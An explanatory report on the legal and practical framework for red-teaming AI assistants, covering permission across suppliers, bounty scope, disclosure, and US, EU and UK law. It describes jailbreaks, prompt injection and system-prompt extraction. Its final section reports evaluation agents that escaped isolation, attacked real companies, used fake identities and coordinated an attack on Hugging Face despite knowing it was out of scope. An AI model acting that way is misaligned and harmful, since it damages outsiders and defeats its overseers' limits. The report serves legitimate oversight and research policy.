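Microsoft has extended this approach to AI. The Microsoft Security Testing Rules of Engagement encourage attempts to "break out of AI system boundaries", including by bypassing restrictions in the system prompt, as long as testers stay within their own tenant (a customer's separate area of the service) or one they have explicit permission to test. Testers may not extract training data or model weights. If the shoe shop ran its assistant on Azure, it could authorise a tester in writing, and Microsoft's published rules would provide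 the host's permission.

It is less clear whether those rules cover a model that another developer trained. They apply to services that Microsoft owns or manages, so a model that Microsoft runs on its own servers seems to qualify. But customers must also follow the terms under which they bought the service, and those may include conditions from the developer. Microsoft could settle this by listing the models whose developers have agreed to its rules.

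The cloud precedent is also weaker for finished services than for rented machines. AWS bars customers from penetration testing Connect Customer, one of its hosted services, because of the "inherent risk of damage". Customers who rent a bare machine can damage little beyond their own software, but customers of a finished service share much more of the system. Most AI assistants are finished services. But a jailbreak usually affects only the tester's own session, so providers have good reason to permit conversational tests from the tester's own account, and less reason to permit attacks on the servers that run the assistant.

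### Ways to test across an ownership line

The simplest option is to exclude everything that belongs to someone else. This is quick to write and legally safe, and it may be enough for a payment page that has its own disclosure policy. But it leaves a large gap for an assistant that works mainly through connectors. A tester could check what Wren says about an email but not whether a web page can make Wren send one.

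Providers can instead ask their suppliers for consent in advance. A contract could let testers send ordinary requests to the supplier's service through the assistant if they follow the provider's published rules, use registered test accounts and stay within a daily limit. The supplier would promise not to sue over this testing or close the accounts. Testers aren't parties to the contract, so the provider should publish the clause and have the supplier confirm in writing that testers can rely on it.

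This works best with a few suppliers that want the provider's business, and it gets harder as the number of suppliers grows. If an assistant depends on ten companies and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The provider could still publish permission to test the parts whose suppliers agreed. But a small deployer has little power to bargain with a large AI company, and some connectors aren't covered by any contract because users add the MCP servers themselves.

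Dummy services avoid the need for consent. The provider builds its own task board and mailbox, fills them with invented data, and lets testers connect the assistant to them. Testers can then repeat the marigold test as often as they need without disturbing anyone's colleagues. They can also try attacks that would be reckless on a real service, such as telling the assistant to delete every task. Afterwards, the provider can reset everything and give testers the full records.

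A dummy shows what the assistant tries to do, but it may not show what the real service would allow. The real task board might reject the deletion, ask the user to confirm it, or have a weakness that the dummy lacks. The provider can make the dummy more realistic by copying the real service's published commands and permission settings, but someone has to update the copy whenever the real service changes. Dummies are therefore best for testing whether hostile text can steer the model. To show that an attack works from start to finish, the provider still needs the other company's agreement.

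Testing between the tester's own accounts still uses the real services but avoids involving most bystanders. Microsoft encourages people to create test accounts or trial tenants to test attacks that cross from one account to another. Wren's tester could use one account as the attacker and another as the victim, with two mailboxes and a task board that has no other members. Any private email the assistant leaked would then be one she had written for the test.

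She owns the accounts, but her messages still pass through the email company's servers, and the company's terms may forbid multiple accounts or automated use. Some flaws also need more people than she can imitate, such as an instruction that spreads from one user's assistant to another's. Testing such an instruction on a public service would be a very bad idea.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a tester can do much of the work on her own computer without touching anyone else's servers. She can repeat a test thousands of times and keep the same version indefinitely. The model's licence still applies. A downloaded model lacks the filters, memory and connectors of a commercial product, so a successful attack on it is only a reason to suspect that the product has the same flaw. The evidence is weaker still if the product uses a closed model from another company.

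Finally, the provider can refer the tester to the owner. GitHub advises testers to contact a third party, directly or through a lawyer, before testing any of that party's services. This respects the owner's rights, but the owner may have no disclosure policy, never answer, or say no. When a flaw arises from two parts working together, each company can reasonably say its own part works as designed. The provider can usually bring the companies together more easily than an outside tester can, so it should accept the report first and make the introduction itself.

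For most assistants, a provider could start by permitting tests with dummy services and the tester's own accounts, since these need the fewest agreements. It could then negotiate consent to test the few real connectors that most users rely on, and exclude the others until their operators respond.

### Microsoft pays for flaws in other companies' code

Under the "In Scope By Default" policy Microsoft announced on 11 December 2025, a critical vulnerability can earn a bounty if it has a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services, whoever owns the faulty code. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's Security Response Center, explains that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit, and that vulnerabilities often emerge where components interact. The policy also covers new Microsoft services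 as soon as the company releases them.

Microsoft will offer a reward for flaws in third-party and open-source code if no bounty already exists. It also promises to do whatever it takes to fix the problem, which saves the tester from working out which supplier is responsible. One of its bounties covers third-party components, with awards of $300 to $15,000, but requires reports to show a security impact on Microsoft's service. A flaw in a library Microsoft uses does not qualify if nobody can exploit it through that service.

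Microsoft said it received more than 300 additional reports under the policy and awarded more than $800,000 for flaws that would not previously have qualified, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The policy had been in force for less than seven months when Microsoft's bounty year ended on 30 June 2026, although these figures are often treated as first-year results. Over that whole year, Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, so the new awards were about 4% of the total.

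So Microsoft, at least, could afford the wider scope. The figures don't show how many of the flaws were in other companies' code, because the policy also covers Microsoft's own domains and services that had no bounty before. They also don't show how much staff time went into rejecting reports or negotiating with suppliers. A smaller provider might find that staff time harder to afford than the rewards.

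Paying for a finding does not authorise the access that produced it. Gallagher says researchers must still follow the rules of engagement, which forbid testing systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. Suppose a Microsoft service converts documents with another company's software. A tester may upload a harmful document from her own account and show that the converter exposes data she planted in a second account. Microsoft might pay for this finding even though another company wrote the converter, but it can't permit her to break into that company's servers to look for the same flaw.

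The code and the computer that runs it can have different owners. An open-source library is the easiest case, since a tester can install a copy on her own machine and attack that. Testers can reach a commercial component inside Microsoft's service only through Microsoft. Microsoft's permission covers its own computers but may not override the component's licence. Testing a component that runs on its maker's servers requires the maker's consent, even if a bounty is offered.

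A company's testing scope may not cover even the subsidiaries it owns. Microsoft owns GitHub, LinkedIn and Activision Blizzard, but its rules of engagement exclude all three and refer testers to the subsidiaries' own security teams. An AI provider that acquires another company should likewise say which rules apply to the new products, so that testers don't have to infer this from the name on the website.

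### Reporting a flaw that several providers share

A jailbreak or prompt injection that works on one assistant may work on others. Anthropic asks researchers who find a vulnerability affecting several AI services to send a separate report to each organisation, so that each can assess its own product. Separate reports take more work, but a joint report would reveal each company's weaknesses to its competitors.

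She needs permission from each company before she tests its product, because one company's consent doesn't cover another company's product. If a company doesn't give permission, she can still warn it that its product may have the same flaw and name the product she tested. She should first check that the disclosure rules she accepted allow this. Some companies will close such a report because it contains no working demonstration. A serious flaw is still worth emailing them about, since their staff can run the test in minutes.

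Anthropic bans early disclosure of flaws in its own systems but not of similar flaws in other systems, so a researcher can comply by limiting each report to what happened in the recipient's product.

Publication is harder to separate. Suppose five companies have the same flaw, and the first fixes it after two weeks. If the researcher publishes then, she gives attackers a method to use on the other four. If she waits for all five, the slowest company decides when the public finds out. A reasonable compromise is to give all five the same date at the start, perhaps 90 days away, and extend it only for a company that shows real progress. This deadline may conflict with a policy that requires written notice before publication, so she should state the date in her first report.

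If the flaw comes from a component that all five use, such as a software library for MCP, she should also tell the component's maintainer. A single fix could protect every product that installs the update, including ones she doesn't know about.

### The EU duty to tell component makers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will turn part of this practice into a legal duty for companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, including when the component is open source. The manufacturer must also deal with the vulnerability in its own product and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code or documentation. A manufacturer that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover,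 whichever is higher.

This duty applies from 11 December 2027. A separate duty in Article 14, to report to the authorities, has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A good-faith tester's discovery doesn't trigger these deadlines by itself, because the Act counts exploitation as active only when a "malicious actor" does it without the system owner's permission.

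The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects enforcement authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer need not report a flaw in a component to its maintainer if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows. The manufacturer also has no duty to report if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. Otherwise, it should use the maintainer's established reporting channel, particularly if disclosing an unfixed flaw early could increase the risk.

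Many AI assistants may fall partly outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats an app installed on a phone as covered, but generally not a web application reached only through a browser. Coverage of an installed app extends to remote processing that the app needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for that processing. The same assistant could therefore be covered as a phone app but not in a browser, even though both versions send questions to the same model.

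The position is less certain for a shop whose phone app uses another company's model. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary of the draft guidance from March 2026, says a necessary outside service should be treated more like a third-party component. If that reading holds for the final guidance, the shop would probably have to tell the AI company about a vulnerability it found in the model. It would not have to tell other shops that use the model.

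The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, including a prompt injection that leaks private email. It fits biased hiring advice poorly, because there may be no attacker. The duty to report a component flaw also doesn't give anyone permission to look for one. Manufacturers will have to provide a contact address for reports, including reports about third-party components, and keep a machine-readable list of at least the main components in their software. But they can choose whether to show users that list, so an outside tester may still not know whose code she is testing.

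Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the duty to tell component makers unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them on or after that date. The duty to report active exploitation covers these older products too. Routine software updates usually won't count as substantial modifications, but under the guidance an update may count if it materially alters data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in ways the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Adding a connector to an older assistant could therefore bring it under the full Act.

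## Does a provider's permission protect a tester in law?

A provider's permission protects a tester only partly. Written permission settles most disputes between the tester and that provider. It can also weaken a criminal case against the tester, though the provider can't stop one, and it doesn't protect the tester from claims by other companies or users.

A good safe harbour contains two promises with different legal effects. A provider that promises not to sue gives up a claim it might have had. If it also authorises the research, it may have no claim at all, because the main US hacking law covers only conduct that lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. Neither promise binds a prosecutor, but the authorisation makes prosecution harder, because the owner has publicly given the permission that the tester is accused of lacking. The sample policy in CISA's joint guide contains both promises.

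The three areas of US law that matter most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contract law, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The table shows the likely legal position of a tester who has no permission from anyone. The entries are predictions, because courts have had few chances to apply these laws to AI testing.

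| What the tester does | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Provider's terms | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the assistant from her own account | Probably no violation | Usually a breach | Probably no violation |
| Gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt | Unclear | Usually a breach | Two US agencies disagree |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Possible violation | Usually a breach | Probably no violation |
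| Makes the assistant hand over a stranger's email | Probable violation | A breach | Unclear |
| Breaks into the login system | Violation | A breach | Possible violation |

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

Courts long disagreed about when someone with permission to use a computer "exceeds authorized access" under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some thought using the computer for a forbidden purpose was enough. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime.

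The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A person violates this part of the Act by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The Court compared these limits to gates that are either up or down.

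In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, or whether contracts and policies count too. This matters to AI testers because a provider's ban on jailbreaking usually appears in its terms.

Suppose Wren's tester jailbreaks the assistant from her own account. The provider allows her to send text to the model, and the same model writes both the forbidden answer and the permitted ones. She hasn't entered any file or account that was closed to her. The provider could argue that its output filter is a gate that she bypassed, but the filter blocks certain text for every user and doesn't close off an area of the computer that other users may enter. Such a jailbreak therefore probably falls outside the Act, although the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the point.

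Planting an instruction that makes Wren hand over a stranger's email is much riskier. The stranger's mailbox is clearly off limits, and a court would probably not care that the tester opened it with an English sentence instead of a stolen password. A hidden system prompt is a harder case, because it is a specific text that the provider keeps from users, but it is part of the same input as the user's request.

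A ban may end a tester's authorisation to use any part of the service. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The decision predates *Van Buren*, but a researcher who opens a new account after a suspension still takes a bigger legal risk than one who jailbreaks from an account in good standing.

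An ordinary jailbreak doesn't violate the Act's ban on damaging computers either, but a tester who gets an agent to delete another company's records might violate it even if she never reads anything private.

The provider can authorise access to its own systems, but not to a stranger's mailbox. It can waive its own right to sue, but not the stranger's. The Act normally gives a right to sue only to someone who has lost at least $5,000 in a year. The provider can also promise not to report the tester, but prosecutors can bring a case without its consent.

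### What federal prosecutors have promised

The Justice Department changed its charging policy a year after *Van Buren*, and Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links several of the changes to that case. The best-known change directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Another change may help AI testers more. According to the department, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. That covers a tester who jailbreaks a model to study bias, even if her work doesn't count as security research.

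The department says it concentrates on people who have no authorisation, or who knowingly move from a part of a computer that is open to them into one that isn't. Its example is someone who is allowed to use one email account but reads other users' messages. Before charging anyone under the Act, prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section. If the section advises against charges, prosecutors must tell the Deputy Attorney General before bringing them, and in some cases get approval.

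A tester can't enforce the Justice Department's charging policy in court. The project disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that the department says its policy creates no legal rights. A later administration can rewrite the policy, and state prosecutors can bring charges under their own states' computer crime laws. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy also has no effect on civil claims.

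The good-faith clause also mentions only security flaws. After the 2024 copyright ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reported that the department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne pressed the department about AI research and then wrote a safe harbour. That safe harbour can't replace protection from the department, because no company can promise that prosecutors will ignore a complaint from somebody else.

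### Breach of contract

A jailbreak is most likely to break the provider's terms of service. But a breach of contract isn't a crime, and a court normally awards only the loss that the breach caused. A few dozen prompts cost a large provider almost nothing, so the provider is more likely to close the tester's account than to sue.

The provider can waive its own terms completely, and it should do so in plain words. Otherwise the tester has to guess whether its invitation to jailbreak the system overrides the terms that forbid it. The provider can't waive her contracts with anyone else, such as the company that runs her task board or the university that employs her.

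### Are a model's safeguards a copyright lock?

Congress wrote Section 1201 for things like the encryption on film discs. It forbids people to "circumvent" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Researchers feared that a model's safeguards might count as such a measure. This worried them because a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If it counted every jailbreak prompt as a separate act, a study with 1,000 prompts could cost the researcher at least $200,000.

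Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, a petitioner named Weiss asked for another that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council, and a group of academic researchers then sought to widen the request to "trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and sexual imagery. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office in support of such research.

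The opponents were an association of app makers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. The licensing bodies worried that the exemption would cover any disc player or television with AI in it. They and the copyright owners also argued that researchers' real problem was the providers' terms of service, which the Office has no power to change.

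In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Her first reason was that section 1201 wasn't causing the problem. The researchers were testing services that run on the providers' own computers. A provider can suspend an account, limit queries or change the model without relying on copyright law, and an exemption wouldn't stop it from doing so.

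Her second reason was that the researchers' techniques probably weren't circumvention. To qualify for protection under section 1201, a measure must require a user to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, in order to gain access to the work. The Register compared three barriers with this definition:

- **Account requirements.** A login system is a classic access control, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers described opening new accounts with valid credentials. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even when the user has no right to use it.
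- **Rate limits.** These require users to refrain from doing something, not to supply anything. A program that waits longer after each error message is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it. The Register had little evidence about researchers who rotate their network addresses, but thought this probably wasn't circumvention either.
- **Safeguards on what the model writes.** Filters, system prompts and safety training don't demand a key. An almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through them, and the system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

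The Register also found no example of research that section 1201 had stopped, although account suspensions had hindered some. The petition's supporters cited a jailbreak study that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They also cited Reid Southen, whose accounts Midjourney closed. He had opened two more and finished his project, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

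This criticism of the evidence is fair, but the standard it sets is hard to meet because a researcher who drops a project on a lawyer's advice may leave no record. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the Office on exemptions, gave more weight to academics who said the law had deterred them.

The two agencies also disagreed about whether a jailbreak prompt circumvents a technical measure when it gets a model to reveal a system prompt it was trained to withhold. NTIA thought it does, and the Register thought it probably doesn't. NTIA's argument is reasonable, because the tester obtains a specific hidden text and not just an answer the provider dislikes. A tester's legal position is safer if the provider's scope expressly permits attempts to extract the system prompt.

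A provider can give that permission for its own work, because the law defines circumvention as bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". The Register noted that an exemption limited to authorised research would have been unnecessary for the same reason. But a company that runs a licensed model may not own the copyright in it. HackerOne raised the reverse problem, in which the copyright owner welcomes research but the companies that run separate instances of its system don't. The Register said HackerOne had given no evidence about such cases.

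The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called the reasons for the refusal good news, because a researcher can now cite them against anyone who threatens her with section 1201. They protect her less than an exemption would, because a court could disagree with the Register, who repeatedly described the record as thin. The center also warns that breaking encryption for research that isn't about security is probably still illegal.

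In October 2026 the Register announced that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The exemption for security research is therefore likely to run until October 2030, but it won't fill the gap for AI research. In 2024 the Register declined NTIA's request to interpret the exemption as covering biased or infringing outputs, and it applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to systems whose owner or operator has authorised the research.

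The Office has grouped the new requests, along with the disputed renewal, into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents by 22 February 2027. Anyone who wants this process to protect AI research will need evidence that the last petition lacked, such as an example of a study that a university's lawyers stopped because of section 1201.

### When a company calls testing "hacking"

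A company can accuse a tester of hacking even if none of these laws clearly fits. In February 2024, for example, OpenAI alleged that the *New York Times* had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. The newspaper had supported its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI said that producing these examples took tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

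OpenAI was describing prompts that someone had typed into its own service, not stolen passwords or a break-in. If the newspaper needed that many attempts, OpenAI can reasonably argue that ordinary users would rarely see such copying, but that does not settle whether the newspaper had a right to send the prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office called the allegations vague and saw no clear link to section 1201. After *Van Buren*, prompts alone would also make a weak case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

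The *Times* could afford to answer the accusation, but a graduate student who received the same one in a letter might withdraw her paper, even if she would probably win in court. A provider can reduce testers' fear of such accusations by stating in its scope that it won't treat prompting from a tester's own account as unauthorised access.

### State laws on frontier AI

US states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable models but haven't protected the people who test those models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* examines ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or contains a safe harbour for good-faith research.

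The bills might still affect researchers indirectly. Most of them require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks that involve their models. A developer often can't tell whether a request for help with an attack comes from a criminal or from someone with permission to test the target, so the easiest precaution is to refuse both. Disclose.io labels this effect an inference. The bills that name cyberattacks cover only disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers were also refusing such requests before the bills existed.

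State definitions of a cyberattack vary. A Michigan bill covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and doesn't mention whether the target's owner agreed to it. California's law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a person who uses a model as an assistant, but an automated scanner on an authorised job might be covered. Connecticut's definition covers only access that is unauthorised or exceeds the authorisation given.

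Connecticut's wording gives a scope statement a legal role because a test the owner has authorised isn't a cyberattack under the law, so the developer has no duty to plan against it. The developer may still refuse the request. Disclose.io wants other states to copy the definition and add that nothing in the law requires developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user may test. Congress could override these state laws through the proposed FRONTIER Act, which contains no provision for security research either.

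### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has done more to protect selected evaluators. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including through adversarial testing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how providers can show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, providers that sign the code should normally have qualified independent evaluators assess such a model before release. After release, providers should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe.

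Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation should cover account suspensions, so the code combines the two safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is firmer than requiring researchers to wait for the provider's written notice.

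The protection appears to cover only evaluators whom the provider has accepted under its published criteria. Companies can choose not to sign, as Meta did. Because the promise comes from the provider, it doesn't bind other companies or national prosecutors.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data. Access is authorised if someone entitled to control it consents, so a provider's scope for permitted testing can protect a tester directly. A tester without consent has no general defence of good-faith research. The UK's new defence for testing whether models can produce child sexual abuse material covers only people the government has authorised.

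Several members of the House of Lords want the government to consider a wider defence. Their Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a report within 12 months on whether good-faith security researchers need one, according to disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026). The amendment wouldn't create the defence. By early September 2026, the committee had sat twice that month without reaching the amendment and had one more sitting scheduled. Latvia has moved closer to changing its law. Its defence ministry consulted until 28 August on an amendment that would create a safe harbour for researchers, *Policy Pulse* noted.

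### Is a statute better than a promise?

A legal defence could protect a tester from people who aren't bound by a provider's promise. If Congress passed a broad defence for good-faith AI research, Wren's tester could use it against the provider, the task-board company and a federal prosecutor. No company could withdraw it after an embarrassing result, and a judge would decide whether she had met its conditions.

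But a defence helps only after somebody has sued or charged her, and it wouldn't reopen her account. The 2024 copyright decision is good evidence that losing access matters, because the Register concluded that the providers' control of their services was the obstacle, regardless of section 1201. For ordinary jailbreak research from a tester's own account, where the risk of prosecution already seems low, a promise to keep the account open would probably help more than a new statute.

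A statute is more valuable when a test may reach other people's systems or data. It could give the tester the same protection whichever company objected, if she had designed the test to avoid harm.

The Register had "significant reservations" about an exemption for research on servers that researchers have no legal right to access. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the computing costs the provider would have to bear. These are good reasons not to give every researcher a right to use a provider's service, but weaker reasons to leave researchers open to prosecution, since a law could protect them from criminal charges while allowing the provider to limit their queries.

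Legislators would also have to define which research to protect, and a definition that mentions only security would again leave out studies of bias. A provider can fix such a gap in its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. A code like the EU's could offer some of the benefits of both, because it sets common conditions that every signatory has to honour. If more governments did this, and included independent researchers, a tester comparing five assistants wouldn't have to interpret five different safe harbours.

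## What happens when an AI agent does the testing and leaves the permitted scope?

Wren's tester typed every request herself, so she could stop whenever a test went somewhere unexpected. In many evaluations, an AI agent does the testing instead. An evaluator gives the agent a target and some tools, starts hundreds or thousands of runs, and may not look at the records until later. The scope then has to limit an agent that can work for hours without anyone approving its next step.

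Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises. The evaluator hides secret text, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators often switch off the filters that stop a commercial model from helping with cyberattacks, to see what the model could do without them.

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, all disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real people or organisations. The tests differed in how the evaluators had set the boundary.

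| Tests | What should have kept the agents in scope | What happened outside it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's own | Instructions naming the permitted networks, with the internet open | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's security team |
| Run with the contractor Irregular for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Isolation from the internet, which was missing | Models from all three companies broke into real systems | Anthropic, in a review of old records |
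| OpenAI's own | Isolation, which failed | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

### AISI relied on instructions

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

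Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are only rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

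The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself. AISI later informed GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

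A mistake in some prompts implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also left the permitted scope in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

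### Irregular's tests had no working isolation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs for signs of a similar problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that builds simulated environments in which AI companies test their models.

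In four runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. The agent had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it, gaining access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, an agent published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent then entered that company's systems. In the sixth run, an agent broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

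The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so without the review they might never have found out.

The first search also missed a case. In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August while gathering records for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

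Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says that the Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an organisation that Meta hasn't named. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had acted much as other companies' models had.

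In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, the contractor, says it normally checks that its invented company names don't belong to anyone, but it missed this little-known domain, and models from several customers attacked the domain. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario. That fits the name clash but is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario.

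Irregular adds that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 independent simulations would be 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. So even a very low rate per simulation can put outsiders at considerable risk over many simulations.

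Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. It also plans to recheck names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the first check.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable and have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. During testing, they should use a live monitor that has been given the scope and can end a run.

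The rules also change how evaluators word the scope. An evaluator should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, but the statement about access becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

### OpenAI's isolation failed

OpenAI had isolated its test environment from the internet and tested the isolation. In July, its agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

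The agents were working on an evaluation called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They conclude that these agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. A few agents declined.

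OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain internet access it wasn't supposed to have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the affected service without understanding how far the agents had gone, and OpenAI resumed testing. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its models the next day. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and said it would contact the owners of affected services.

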